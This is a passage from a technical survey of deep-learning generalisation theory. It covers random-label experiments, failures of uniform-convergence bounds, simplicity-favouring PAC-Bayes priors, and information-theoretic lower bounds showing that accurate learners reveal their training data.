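For a loss of 0 or 1, they extend Wang and Mao's equality to models that make training errors, provided that the order of the examples does not affect training. Let a be the expected training error, b the expected true error, and H(x) the entropy of an event with probability x. With as many ghost examples as training examples, the information that one loss carries about whether its example was in the training set is exactly

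H((a + b)/2) − H(a)/2 − H(b)/2

A classifier that mislabels 1% of its training images and 4% of new ones has a value of 0.0049 nats. One can calculate the 4% from this value and the training error, but the only general way to measure the value is to check the model's losses on examples it was not trained on, which would give the 4% directly. The equality therefore doesn't provide an independent way to find the test error.

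### Paired data and repeated training

The same difficulty arises when using these bounds for certification. Estimating the information requires collecting 2n examples and training repeatedly with different coin flips. Wang and Mao trained a linear classifier on synthetic data 5,000 times for each sample size, but the computation needed for neural networks limited them to far fewer runs. An exact calculation from the weights would average over all 2^n outcomes of the coin flips, or n + 1 for the leave-one-out version. As with plain mutual information, anyone with enough spare examples to estimate the bound could use them as a test set instead.

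The usual reply is that the aim is explanation. Lu and colleagues call the candidate pools "purely analytical tools", and Steinke and Zakynthinou's ghost examples are also hypothetical. This reply is good when a theorem bounds the CMI using a property of the algorithm. For example, a proof that training is differentially private bounds the gap without anyone collecting ghost examples, and also gives a reason why the gap is small.

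The reply is weaker for measured values. A small value for the loss differences shows that the model performs similarly on training and ghost examples, which is nearly what a small gap means, but it doesn't explain why training produced such a model. A small value for the weights would explain more, but that value is usually at its maximum when training is deterministic. A small gap also doesn't always imply a small value, even for the loss differences. Yueksel (2026), in *An Accuracy–Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information*, proves that for some learning problems an accurate learner's loss differences must carry on the order of n bits of information about which examples were used, although the gap shrinks as n grows.

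## Can a bound over a whole class explain trained networks?

Since 2016, researchers have disagreed about whether any bound over a whole class of functions can explain why trained networks generalise. Covering numbers, VC dimension, fat-shattering dimension and Rademacher complexity all measure a whole class, whereas conditional mutual information depends on a particular training algorithm and data distribution.

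### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard image classifiers on two versions of the same data, one with the true labels and one with every label replaced by a randomly chosen category. In the second version, the images carried no information about the labels. They used the same networks and training settings for both. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten categories, guessing gives 10% accuracy.

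| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

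Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on the true ones. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels and 0.11% test accuracy. The CIFAR-10 networks also fitted images made of pure noise. As Zhang and colleagues randomised a larger share of the labels, the test error rose steadily towards 90%.

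A bound that holds for every data distribution must also hold when each image's label is picked at random. Trained on such labels, the small Inception network had no training errors and a test error of 90%, so any valid bound on the gap between its training and test error must be at least 90 percentage points. If the bound depends only on the architecture, the number of examples and the training settings, it has the same value for the true labels, where the measured gap was 14 percentage points.

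This rules out VC dimension as an explanation. Rademacher complexity also depends on the images, but these were the same with true and random labels, so it is ruled out too. Zhang and colleagues also rule out uniform stability, which measures how much replacing one training example can change the loss in the worst case over all data sets, and so can't distinguish true labels from random ones.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the experiment also counts against the idea that training reaches only a small, simple part of the class. If the networks that training can reach formed a simple class, none of them could fit random labels, and the high true error would have come with a high training error. Explicit limits on the weights made little difference. With weight decay and dropout, which switches off random units during training, the ImageNet network still fitted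 91% of the random labels. AlexNet with weight decay was an exception and failed to converge on random labels.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples with d inputs each. They project the examples onto a line, which takes d weights, and give each example one hidden unit that switches on just before that example's position. Each unit affects only its own example and later ones on the line, so they can set its output weight to fit that example's label without changing the output for earlier ones. For the CIFAR-10 images, which have 2,352 inputs each after cropping, 102,352 weights are enough. The networks in the table have 12 to 17 times as many.

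The experiment does not rule out bounds that use the trained weights, since these can differ between the two versions. The spectral complexity of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, for example, was larger for random labels. But Zhang and colleagues had already found that a larger norm need not mean a larger test error. They fitted MNIST exactly with a linear method that chooses the shortest possible weight vector. The test error was 1.2% and the vector's length about 220. After they preprocessed the images with a wavelet transform, the error fell to 0.6%, but the length rose to 390.

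### Norm-based bounds that rise with more data

Nagarajan and Kolter tested the newer bounds differently in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019). They trained fully connected networks with five layers of 1,024 units on 128 to 32,768 MNIST images, stopping each run when 99% of the images had a margin of at least 10. A good bound should fall as the number of images grows, just as the test error does.

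The test error fell as n^(−0.43). The product of the spectral norms grew in proportion to n, and the distance of the weights from their initial values grew at least as fast as n^0.4. The spectral bound of Bartlett and colleagues and a related PAC-Bayes bound both have √n in the denominator, but their numerators grew faster, so the bounds rose as about n^0.68. Quadrupling the number of images cut the test error by about 45% and multiplied the bounds by about 2.6. Parameter-counting bounds are large, but they fall as 1/√n.

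One could try to repair this by measuring distances from the centre of the region that training reaches, instead of from the initial weights. Nagarajan and Kolter tested this by training two networks from the same starting point on independent samples, and found that the distance between the final networks also grew with n. They also considered whether the networks have large outputs only near the training images, which would make the margins misleading, but *Explaining generalization in deep learning* reports that the evidence for this was not strong. The rising bounds came from networks trained on batches of a single image, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches.

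### A classifier that fails when the noise is flipped

Nagarajan and Kolter then asked whether uniform convergence could work with a smaller class. They took the smallest class that could still be useful, which contains only the functions that the training algorithm outputs. One may also exclude a share δ of unlucky training sets. The tightest bound of this kind is the largest difference between true error and error on a training set, over all the remaining functions and training sets. The bound is therefore small only if each function's true error is close to its error on every remaining training set, including those it was not learned from.

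Their example is a linear classifier. Each input has a few signal coordinates and D noise coordinates. The signal part is 2yu, where y is the label, +1 or −1, and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n, with n the number of training examples. The noise coordinates are independent Gaussians with variance 32/D, so the noise part has squared length of about 32. Training starts from zero weights and takes one gradient step. The signal weights become 2nu, and the noise weights become the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

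Suppose D = 1,024n. The classifier is right when its output times the label is positive, and this product has two parts:

| Input | From the signal | From the noise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New example | 4 | 0, give or take 1 | wrong about 3 times in 100,000 |
| Training example | 4 | 32, give or take 1 | right |
| Training example with its noise flipped | 4 | −32, give or take 1 | wrong |

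The classifier has almost no true error, but it misclassifies every example in the flipped training set. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the flipped set is exactly as likely as the original. If we exclude a quarter of all possible training sets, a random training set and its flipped version each have a one in four chance of being excluded, so both remain for at least half of all training sets. The class therefore includes a function whose true error is close to 0 but whose error on one of the remaining training sets is 1, and any uniform convergence bound must be close to 1 or larger.

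The usual norm-based bound is no better. Here the weight vector has length 6√n, the inputs have length about 5.7 and the margins are about 36, so the term 2BR/(γ√n) is about 1.9 for any number of examples.

### Two spheres

The second example uses a neural network and has no coordinates that are pure noise. One class of points lies on a sphere of radius 1 in 1,000 dimensions, and the other on a sphere of radius 1.1 with the same centre. Nagarajan and Kolter trained a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units on n points, with n ranging from about 4,000 to 65,000. Its test error fell roughly as 1/√n.

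They then moved each training point to the nearest position on the other sphere and changed its label to match. The new set has the same distribution as the original, because the points are spread uniformly over both spheres. The network misclassified every point in the new set, even when the set had about 60,000 points. Plots show that the decision boundary bulges around each training point far enough to include the nearest part of the other sphere. Near freshly sampled points, the boundary mostly runs between the two spheres.

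Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that training a large network typically produces a decision boundary that is simple overall but has many small distortions that depend on the particular training set. The overall simplicity would explain the low test error, while the distortions would make uniform convergence bounds fail.

Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021), in *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, traced the failure on the spheres to a property of ReLU networks. Without added constants, multiplying an input by 1.1 multiplies the output by 1.1 and leaves its sign unchanged, so such a network cannot tell the spheres apart by radius. They analysed infinitely wide networks that have a constant only at the output. If f is the output at a point on the inner sphere, the output at the matching point on the outer sphere is

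1.1f − 0.1c

where c depends on the training data and on the typical size of that constant at initialisation. Suppose the inner sphere has label +1. Training pushes f to 1 at an inner training point, so the network misclassifies the matching outer point unless c is above 11. At a new inner point, f might be only 0.3, and then a c above 3.3 is enough.

Bachmann and colleagues find that a larger constant at the output removes the effect, both in theory and in experiments with finite networks. They conclude that the failure comes from this data set and the network's bias towards angles over distances, and they question its relevance to realistic data. This is a good objection to generalising from the spheres, but it does not affect the linear theorem, and a network that passes this one test could still fail on another equally likely set.

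### Which bounds the theorem covers

In both examples, the classifier's error on the bad training set is higher than its true error. The theorem therefore applies to *two-sided* bounds, which limit the difference between true and training error in both directions. It would not apply to a truly *one-sided* bound, which limits only how far the true error can exceed the training error. This is what people who use a classifier mainly worry about.

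According to Nagarajan and Kolter, existing techniques are in effect two-sided. Techniques such as Hoeffding's inequality limit deviations equally in both directions, and even PAC-Bayes bounds, usually stated as one-sided, are nearly vacuous in these examples. The theorem also covers bounds that give each function its own value. It does not cover training with explicit regularisation such as weight decay, or show that uniform convergence fails for networks trained on photographs.

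Glasgow, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails*, extended the result to one-sided bounds under a stronger assumption. They require one bound to work for a whole family of distributions, for example for every possible direction of the signal, because the person who designs the bound does not know the true direction. In the linear example, if the signal is reversed but the labels and noise stay the same, training gives a classifier that still fits the original training set, since the noise contributes 32 and the signal −4, but gets nearly every new example from the original distribution wrong. A class used for both directions must contain such classifiers, so even a one-sided bound for the whole class is vacuous.

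Glasgow and colleagues also prove that generalisation is possible where these bounds fail. In a linear problem and in a two-layer network that learns an XOR-type rule, any classifier with nearly the largest possible margin has almost no test error if the signal is strong enough, but a classifier with half that margin may fail completely. Classical margin bounds cannot capture this difference. If a bound is proportional to 1/γ, where γ is the margin, halving the margin only doubles the bound. To allow for total failure, the bound must be at least 1 at half the margin, so it must be at least 0.5 at the full margin. These results need the input dimension to be at least a constant times the number of examples, n. Uniform convergence works when there are far more examples than dimensions.

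### Bounds that see only the trained model and its data

An alternative to uniform convergence is to look for a formula that accurately estimates the true error from the trained model and its training set. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that no such formula can be accurate for all algorithms and distributions. Yiding Jiang and colleagues had already tested more than a dozen measures in 2020 and found none that met this standard.

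Suppose that a class has VC dimension d, that some function in it makes no errors, and that inputs are drawn uniformly from d points that the class shatters. The training set has n examples, where n is at most d/2. If the algorithm outputs the true function, its true error is 0. If it instead outputs a randomly chosen function that fits the training set, its true error is at least about 0.25, because the training set contains at most half of the d points.

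If the true labels are random, each pair of trained function and training set has the same probability in both situations. A formula that depends only on the pair can't be used to distinguish the two situations, so in at least one of them it will often be wrong by about 0.125 or more.

The condition on n is easy to meet. A two-layer ReLU network with 240,784 weights can fit any labels on 120,000 images of 784 pixels, by Zhang and colleagues' construction, so the theorem applies when it trains on 60,000 images. But the theorem concerns the whole range of algorithms and labellings, so it does not imply that a particular bound is loose for a particular network trained on real labels.

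Gastpar and colleagues next allow the formula to depend on the training algorithm as well. They show that if an algorithm learns some functions in a rich enough class well, its error cannot be easy to estimate on every distribution. For example, let each input be a list of d numbers from 0 to 10, and let its label be the remainder when a weighted sum of those numbers is divided by 11. Suppose that, with n examples, the algorithm is biased towards a family of functions with n free weights. Since n equations in n unknowns usually have a solution, it will usually find a function in the family that fits the data, whether or not the true function belongs to the family. The error is probably 0 if the true function is in the family, and is 10/11 if it is not. For such algorithms, no formula can estimate the error to within about 0.45 with a probability above 0.6, whereas tossing a coin to choose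 between the two values succeeds half the time.

Gastpar and colleagues conclude that a bound for overparameterised networks should state the distributions or algorithms for which it is tight. They acknowledge that a bound may not need to be tight everywhere, since anyone can compute it for a trained model and see whether it is useful. That seems right for certification. Their result is more damaging to the use of bounds as explanations, because a formula that is accurate for real images must rely on some property of real images, and no such property appears in the proofs of most bounds.

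### Favouring simple functions

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". On this view, the random-label experiment only undermines bounds that give every function the same penalty, based on the size of the whole class. The bound that replaces ln|H| with ln(1/P(h)), where P(h) is the prior probability of the function h, avoids this problem.

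The proof is a small change to the one for finite classes. Each function gets its own allowance instead of a shared ε, and that allowance is chosen so that Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of exceeding it to P(h) × δ. The prior probabilities sum to at most 1, so the chance that any function exceeds its allowance is at most δ. Wilson suggests a prior that favours functions with short computer programs. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, but the size of the stored model is an upper limit on it, apart from small constants.

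This bound passes the random-label test. A given function fits 50,000 random labels in ten categories with probability 10^(−50,000), so the functions that fit have a total prior probability of about that size on average, whatever the prior. Any function that fits then has a complexity ln(1/P(h)) of at least about 115,000 nats, which makes the bound at least 1.07. If a network that fits the true labels compresses to 10,000 bits, its bound is 0.26. Lotfi and colleagues used a prior of this kind to compute non-vacuous bounds for language models.

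Wilson illustrates the idea with a degree-150 polynomial that has a stronger penalty on higher powers. It fits simple data with a simple curve, but it can also pass through every point of pure noise. A Gaussian process, a classical statistical model, reproduces Zhang and colleagues' results with partly random labels on CIFAR-10. The probability it assigns to the training labels, which is closely related to a PAC-Bayes bound, falls as the share of random labels grows.

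Wilson notes that the fat-shattering dimension might also pass the test if networks could only fit random labels with small margins. But this dimension is hard to compute for networks.

Nagarajan and Kolter's objection still applies when the bound favours simple functions. If we replace ln(1/δ) with ln(2/δ), the allowance for each function also limits how far its training error can exceed its test error. In the linear example, the trained classifier gets every example wrong in a training set that is as likely as its own, so its allowance must be close to 1. For 60,000 examples, this means ln(1/P(h)) must be about 120,000 nats or more, whatever the prior. The noise weights contain too much information about the training set to have a short description.

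A short description exists only for a different classifier, in which the noise weights are zero. Nagarajan and Kolter suspect that the strong bounds others have proved for compressed or otherwise modified networks work the same way, by removing the part that depends on the particular training set. In response to such doubts, Wilson argues that compressed networks often perform nearly as well as the originals, and that some recent bounds for language models do not rely on compression.

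The same reasoning can count against Nagarajan and Kolter's conjecture. If a prior-weighted bound of 0.26 holds for the exact networks that training produces, then except in rare cases these networks cannot misclassify whole data sets as likely as their training sets. A small bound for an unmodified network is therefore evidence that it does not behave like the linear example.

Another open question is why training finds functions with short descriptions. Wilson's answer is that simple solutions take up most of the volume of weight space, and that this bias towards simple solutions is stronger in larger networks. He cites experiments in which weights were drawn at random until a network fitted the training data. These networks generalised about as well as those trained with SGD. *Deep lifts* (2026) describes related proofs. Buzaglo and colleagues showed in 2024 that randomly sampled networks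 generalise if they fit noiseless labels from a suitable network, and Harel and colleagues extended this to noisy labels, but only for networks with binary weights. Wilson concedes that how and why network size affects the bias towards simple solutions is still poorly understood.

### Replacing the trained predictor, or counting only perfect fits

Another way to defend uniform convergence is to apply it to a simpler predictor that behaves almost like the trained one. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, call this a surrogate. The expected gap of the trained predictor is then the sum of three terms:

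- the true error of the trained predictor minus that of the surrogate
- the surrogate's own generalisation gap
- the surrogate's training error minus that of the trained predictor

Uniform convergence has to control only the second term. In the linear example, the natural surrogate is the classifier with its noise weights set to zero. It makes no training or test errors, and it hardly varies with the training set, so the class of surrogates contains essentially one function. The first term is the error rate caused by the noise weights, 3 in 100,000, and the third term is zero.

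Negrea and colleagues apply this to linear regression with more weights than examples, where the learner picks the shortest weight vector that fits the noisy data exactly. They prove that uniform convergence fails for this predictor, even over the class of predictors that typical training sets produce. The surrogate is the shortest vector that fits the same data with the label noise removed. If the noise has variance σ², the surrogate's training error on the noisy labels is about σ². Under suitable conditions on the inputs, the true errors of the surrogate and the original predictor are also close to σ². The original predictor has no training error, so the gap of σ² comes almost entirely from the third term.

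The first and third terms still need a separate argument. In regression, both can be calculated because the source of the noise is known. For a network trained on photographs, nobody knows which part of the weights to remove, so the method shows what an explanation might look like but doesn't provide one. Negrea and colleagues describe the method as separating the part of generalisation that uniform convergence explains from the rest.

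Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, keep the trained predictor but consider only functions that fit the training set exactly. This excludes the linear example's flipped training set, because the classifier does not fit it. Restricting the class this way is standard for noiseless data, and they showed that it can also work with noise.

They study linear regression with Gaussian inputs. Let T be the sum of the variances of the input coordinates, B a limit on the length of the weight vector, and w* the true weights. If B is at least the length of w*, every weight vector of length at most B that fits the data exactly has a true squared error of at most about

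B²T/n

The shortest vector that fits has length about ‖w*‖ + σ√(n/T) if the variance is spread over many more than n directions. Putting this in for B gives

(σ + ‖w*‖√(T/n))²

As the second term shrinks, the bound approaches σ², the lowest possible error. If σ is 0.5 and the second term is 0.05, the lowest possible error is 0.25 and the bound is 0.30. To get this close, the constant multiplying the sum of the two terms has to be almost exactly 1. Even a factor of 2 would raise the bound to 0.60, and earlier results of the same form had a large constant and extra logarithms.

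This is a strong reply to the claim that uniform convergence cannot handle models that fit noise. A norm explains the result, and the bound holds for every short vector that fits. But the bound relies on Gaussian inputs and a linear model. Koehler and colleagues see no reason it should not hold more widely, but they have not proved it. Glasgow and colleagues point out that a 2021 analysis of another linear setting found such bounds still loose for the shortest vector.

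### What would settle the dispute

By 2026, some commentators had concluded that bounds over a whole class could not explain trained networks. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) describes uniform-convergence bounds, including those based on norms, as vacuous at practical scale. Essays posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2026 go furthest, treating the random-label experiments and Nagarajan and Kolter's results as the end of the attempt to explain deep learning with generalisation bounds.

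A few days later, the same writer partly retreated in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. The post credits theories of very wide networks, which describe how signals and weights change during training and have produced a practical rule for transferring training settings from small networks to large ones. But these theories address other questions, and the post still calls the two results "genuinely damning" for PAC-Bayes and uniform convergence.

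That conclusion is too strong for PAC-Bayes, since a prior that favours simple functions passes the random-label test, and Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem covers only particular examples. It is also too strong for uniform convergence in general, because Lei and Xie's bound stayed below 1 for very wide networks with one hidden layer. But for deep networks, none of the replies so far gives a uniform bound for the network that training actually produces.

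Commenters under the post disagreed about whether volume in weight space could fill this gap. One suggested that SGD finds simpler functions more easily because they take up more volume. Others replied that the theory behind this idea describes Bayesian learning, which averages over all weights that fit the data, and that showing how networks can generalise well does not explain why those trained with SGD do.

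A test of Nagarajan and Kolter's conjecture on real data would be useful evidence. Their examples rely on a transformation that leaves the distribution unchanged, such as flipping the noise or moving points between spheres. Nobody knows a comparable transformation for photographs. Finding one that made ordinary networks fail on the transformed training set would greatly strengthen the conjecture. A small two-sided bound for an unmodified deep network would be evidence against it.

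Nagarajan and Kolter also list what a full explanation would need. The bound should be small, vary with width and depth as the true gap does, apply to the unmodified network that SGD produces, grow with the share of random labels, and fall with more data at the same rate as the gap. In 2019, they knew of no bound that met all five conditions. Prior-weighted bounds can now be small and grow with the share of random labels, and Wilson reports that some of them tighten as models grow. It is less clear whether they apply to the unmodified network or fall at the right rate with more data.

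Other methods may work in cases where uniform convergence fails. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) argues that no single classical mechanism should be expected to account for all generalisation. It calls for a theorem that separates the cases where algorithmic stability explains generalisation from those where it cannot. A similar theorem for uniform convergence would have to use properties of the data and the training algorithm to identify when trained networks resemble the linear example and when they resemble Koehler and colleagues' regression.

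## Does accurate learning force a model to carry information about its data?

Bounds based on mutual information and conditional mutual information (CMI) are specific to one algorithm and one distribution, so they avoid the objections to bounds over a whole class. But if accurate learning requires a learner's output to carry a lot of information about its training set, these bounds are large for every accurate learner and cannot explain a small generalisation gap.

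Raef Bassily and co-authors proved the first result of this kind in 2018, showing that mutual information bounds fail for learners that output a threshold function fitting their training data. According to *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds* (Livni, 2023), Livni and Shay Moran extended this to every learner of thresholds, whatever kind of function it outputs. The bounds fail because inputs can lie arbitrarily close together, and a threshold that separates them needs unlimited numerical precision. High dimension is not the cause, since a threshold has a single parameter. Conditional mutual information (CMI) can stay small for thresholds, but the later results concern a problem in which CMI bounds fail too.

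### Stochastic convex optimisation

In *stochastic convex optimisation*, the model is a vector w of d weights with length at most R. Each example z has a loss that is convex in w, so the loss at the midpoint between two weight vectors is at most the average of their losses. The loss also changes by at most L times the distance that w moves. The goal is to use n examples to choose a w with small *excess error*, which is its expected loss on a new example minus the lowest expected loss of any permitted w.

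Theorists use this problem because they know what a good bound should give. The best possible excess error is of order LR/√n, whatever the number of weights d, and stochastic gradient descent achieves it. Gradient descent with suitable settings does too, and its generalisation gap is also of order LR/√n. But some learners that minimise the training loss overfit unless n is at least of order d. The class therefore contains badly overfitted models that good algorithms avoid, and many people suspect the same is true of large networks.

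Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2022) adapted the information bounds to this setting in *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods*. They bounded the expected generalisation gap by LR√(2I(W;S)/n) and by LR√(8 CMI/n). For one simple learner, both bounds are within a factor of 2 of the true gap. When they fail on other problems, it is because the information terms are large, not because the inequalities are loose.

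### Gradient descent

Haghifam and colleagues then built a problem on which gradient descent reveals its whole training set. Each of the n training examples is a list of d = 1.5 × n² × 2ⁿ fair coin flips, 0 or 1, so about 1.5n² of the coordinates are 0 in every example. They designed the loss so that gradient descent moves the weights at these coordinates by one full step and leaves the others near zero.

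Anyone who sees the weights can therefore list the coordinates that are zero in every training example. A fresh example is almost never zero in all of them, so the weights reveal nearly every hidden coin in the CMI construction. The CMI is then of order n, and the bound does not shrink as n grows, although the true gap shrinks as 1/√n.

Adding Gaussian noise to the final weights does not solve the problem. Noise of standard deviation σ on each of the d weights has a total length of about σ√d, so it changes the loss noticeably unless σ is below about 1/√d, which is exponentially small in n. Hiding the weights that reveal the data would take noise comparable to their size, about n^(−1.5). No noise level can both hide these weights and leave the loss nearly unchanged, even if it is chosen with knowledge of the data distribution. Two PAC-Bayes bounds fail on the same problem for the same reason.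 These failures are a reason for caution about the common practice of analysing a noisy copy of the trained network, at least when the noise is equal in all directions.

However, this construction needs an unrealistic number of weights, about 2 × 10³⁴ for 100 examples. A second instance by Haghifam and colleagues, in which each input has a single non-zero coordinate, needs only 2n² weights for n examples, or 20,000 for 100. Even bounds computed from the losses do not vanish on that instance. Both results concern only gradient descent, so another accurate learner might still reveal less about its data.

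### Every accurate learner

Livni proved a lower bound on the mutual information between any accurate learner's output and its training data. The data are vectors whose d coordinates are each 1/√d or −1/√d, so every example has length 1. Each coordinate has its own unknown bias, and the loss of an output w on an example z is the squared distance between them. The best w is the mean of the distribution, so the learner has to estimate d biases.

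The proof uses a *fingerprinting lemma*, a tool from privacy research. The only evidence about a coordinate's bias is the n signs in the training set, so an estimate that follows the bias must also correlate with the chance deviations of those signs. This correlation requires the model to carry information about the signs, and that information adds up across coordinates. For a learner with excess error ε, the total is at least of order d/(ε⁵n⁶), up to logarithms. For learners that nearly minimise the training loss, a finer analysis shows that Xu and Raginsky's bound can at best be of order √(d/n), the same order as the bound from covering the weights. The version that treats examples one at a time also grows with the dimension.

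Yet the problem is easy. The squared lengths cancel in the gap, leaving 2w·(z̄ − μ), where z̄ is the training mean and μ the true mean. If w has length at most 1, this is at most twice the distance between the two means, and that distance is at most 1/√n on average. With 60,000 examples, the expected gap of any learner is therefore at most about 0.008 in any dimension. Here a bound over the whole class succeeds where the algorithm-specific bounds fail, which is the reverse of the pattern in the dispute over uniform convergence.

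Livni's theorem is consistent with the dimension-free bounds for the Gibbs algorithm and for noisy gradient descent, because in high dimension the noise or temperature that makes those bounds useful also prevents the algorithm from learning.

Livni left open whether CMI could do better. Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) showed in *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization* that it cannot. They use the same kind of data with the loss −w·z, and consider learners whose excess error is at most ε with high probability on every distribution. Every such learner has a CMI of at least order 1/ε² on some distribution. If the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least as fast as a fixed parabola, the lower bound is of order 1/ε. The conference version requires d to be at least of order n⁴ ln n, but a version posted online requires only n² ln n.

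The best learners need about 1/ε² examples, so a sample-efficient learner reveals a constant fraction of the coins, and its CMI bound is of order LR at any sample size. Applying the bound to one pair at a time does not improve it. The result also implies that no sample-efficient learner can reconstruct its output from a small subset of its examples.

A learner with more data than it needs can limit its CMI to about 1/ε² bits by picking that many examples at random and ignoring the rest. For an excess error of ε = 0.1, that is roughly 100 examples, and with 60,000 available the CMI generalisation bound is about 0.1 if L = R = 1. Accurate learning conflicts with low CMI only when the learner gets as much accuracy as possible from its data.

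A large CMI could in principle come from a little information about every example, but not enough to identify any. Attias and colleagues rule this out by considering an adversary who knows the distribution, sees the model and one example, and must decide whether the example came from the training set or is fresh. For every efficient learner, there is a distribution on which the adversary recognises a constant fraction of the training set and almost never mistakes a fresh example for a training example.

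Voitovych, Haghifam and colleagues (2025), in *On the Dichotomy Between Privacy and Traceability in ℓₚ Stochastic Convex Optimization*, reduced the dimension this takes. If the excess error ε is of order 1/√n, a dimension d of order n ln(1/ξ) is enough, where ξ is the permitted chance of wrongly identifying a fresh example as training data. They also compare these learners with differentially private ones, which limit how much any one example can affect the output. With a privacy parameter of 1, the best private learners reach an excess error of about 1/√n + √d/n, up to logarithms. For 60,000 examples and 1.8 million weights, the two terms are 0.004 and 0.022. A learner can match the private rate without making any training example identifiable, but one that beats it by more than a logarithmic factor must make on the order of 1/ε² examples identifiable.

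Classification does not show the same sharp divide. Voitovych and colleagues prove that for a class of VC dimension k, an adversary can recognise at most about k ln² n of n training examples, which is a small share when n is much larger than k. The bound covers thresholds, which no private algorithm can learn.

### Information in the loss differences

Yueksel proved that Wang and Mao's bound, which uses only loss differences, is not always small for accurate learners. The limits above did not settle this, because they all apply to information in the weights, and the losses may carry much less.

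The theorem covers linear predictors with weights of length at most 1. The loss is a smooth convex function of w·z with a non-zero slope at zero, such as the logistic loss, and may include a penalty on the length of w. The data are again sign vectors with independent coordinates, and d is at least a constant times n, typically 32n. If a learner is accurate on every distribution of this kind, using about as few examples as that accuracy allows, then on some distribution its loss differences carry on the order of n bits about the coins. Any learner in this setting has a gap of at most 4L/√n, where L is the steepest slope of the loss. A computer checked the main proofs in Lean, a language for formal proofs.

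The table compares the dimensions, leaving out unspecified constants.

| Result | Learners | What they reveal | Weights needed | At n = 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haghifam and colleagues, second instance | gradient descent | enough that bounds from losses never vanish | 2n² | 7 billion |
| Livni | accurate learners that nearly minimise training loss | mutual information of order d | n | 60,000 |
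| Attias and colleagues | every efficient accurate learner | CMI of order n | n² ln n | 40 billion |
| Voitovych and colleagues | every learner with excess error of order 1/√n | order n recognisable examples | n ln(1/ξ) | 280,000 for ξ = 0.01 |
| Yueksel | every efficient accurate learner with weights in the unit ball | order n bits in the loss differences | 32n | 1.9 million |

Yueksel's theorem requires the learner to be accurate on the whole family of distributions. A learner that always outputs the best weights for one distribution is perfectly accurate on that distribution, but its output carries no information about its training data.

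### When the model is the training mean

Ridge regularisation, which adds the penalty ‖w‖²/2 to the loss −w·z, shows where the information comes from. The training mean z̄ minimises the total training loss, and its excess error is at most 1/(2n). Suppose that all the biases are zero. Take one pair, with training example t and ghost example g. The penalty is the same for both, so the ghost's loss minus the training example's loss is

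z̄·t − z̄·g

The mean contains t with weight 1/n, so t contributes (t·t − t·g)/n. This is close to 1/n, because t·t = 1 (t has length 1) and t·g is only about 1/√d in size (g is independent of t). The other n − 1 examples add a random amount that is equally likely to be positive or negative, with standard deviation √(2/(nd)).

An observer who doesn't know which candidate was used for training can guess the coin from the sign of the difference between the two candidates' losses. This difference is close to 1/n or −1/n, depending on the coin, plus random noise from the other examples. The ratio of signal to noise is √(d/(2n)). If d = 2n, the ratio is 1 and the guess is right 84% of the time. If d = 32n, the ratio is 4 and the guess is almost always right. With 784 coordinates and 60,000 examples, the guess is right only 53% of the time.

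The gap, which is the average of ghost loss minus training loss, is also about 1/n. As n grows with d/n fixed, signal and noise shrink together, so the gap goes to zero but the information per pair does not. A number that is always 0.00002 or −0.00002 carries as much information as one that is always 1 or −1. The bound multiplies the square root of this information by the range of the losses, which is 2 here. For d well below n, the result is about √(2d/n), so the bound depends on dimension as it does in parameter counting, even though the observer never sees the weights.

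Yueksel estimated the information in the loss differences for ridge and logistic predictors with slightly biased coordinates, d = 64n, and n between 50 and 3,000. The estimates were 0.89 to 0.92 bits per pair at every sample size. For the ridge predictor, the bound stayed near 2.1, although the gap cannot exceed 2. The bound was 128 to 6,290 times the actual gap.

The guarantee for an arbitrary accurate learner is much weaker than these measurements. The constant in front of n is about 0.0004 for ridge, or about 25 bits for 60,000 examples. The theorem establishes how the information grows with n, but it doesn't show that every accurate learner reveals most of its coins.

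### Noise on the losses

Because the signal is so small, a little noise hides it. If the observer sees each loss difference with Gaussian noise of standard deviation τ, the worst-case information is, up to constants,

n / (1 + (τ/ε)²)

Adding noise about as large as the excess error ε still leaves a constant fraction of a bit of information per pair, and ten times as much noise leaves around a hundredth of that. In the ridge example with 60,000 examples, ε is about 0.000008. Noise of 0.003, which is small compared with the 2-unit range of the losses, reduces the total information across all pairs to around one bit.

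The noise has mean zero and is independent of the coins, so it doesn't change the average loss difference, and the noisy observation still gives a valid bound on the gap. When the noise is as large as the range of the losses, the bound is of order ε. In the ridge experiments, the bound was at most 1.44 times the gap, averaged over distributions.

Weights that carry the same information about the training data can have losses that carry very different amounts under noise. Yueksel compares the training mean z̄ with z̄/‖z̄‖^(2/3), which minimises the training loss when the penalty is ‖w‖⁴/4. Each can be computed from the other, so they carry the same information and an adversary can trace both equally well. But with 60,000 examples, at least 1.9 million coordinates, and noise of 0.00065, the losses of the first carry at most 117 bits on every distribution in the family, while those of the second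 carry at least 7,500 bits on one of them.

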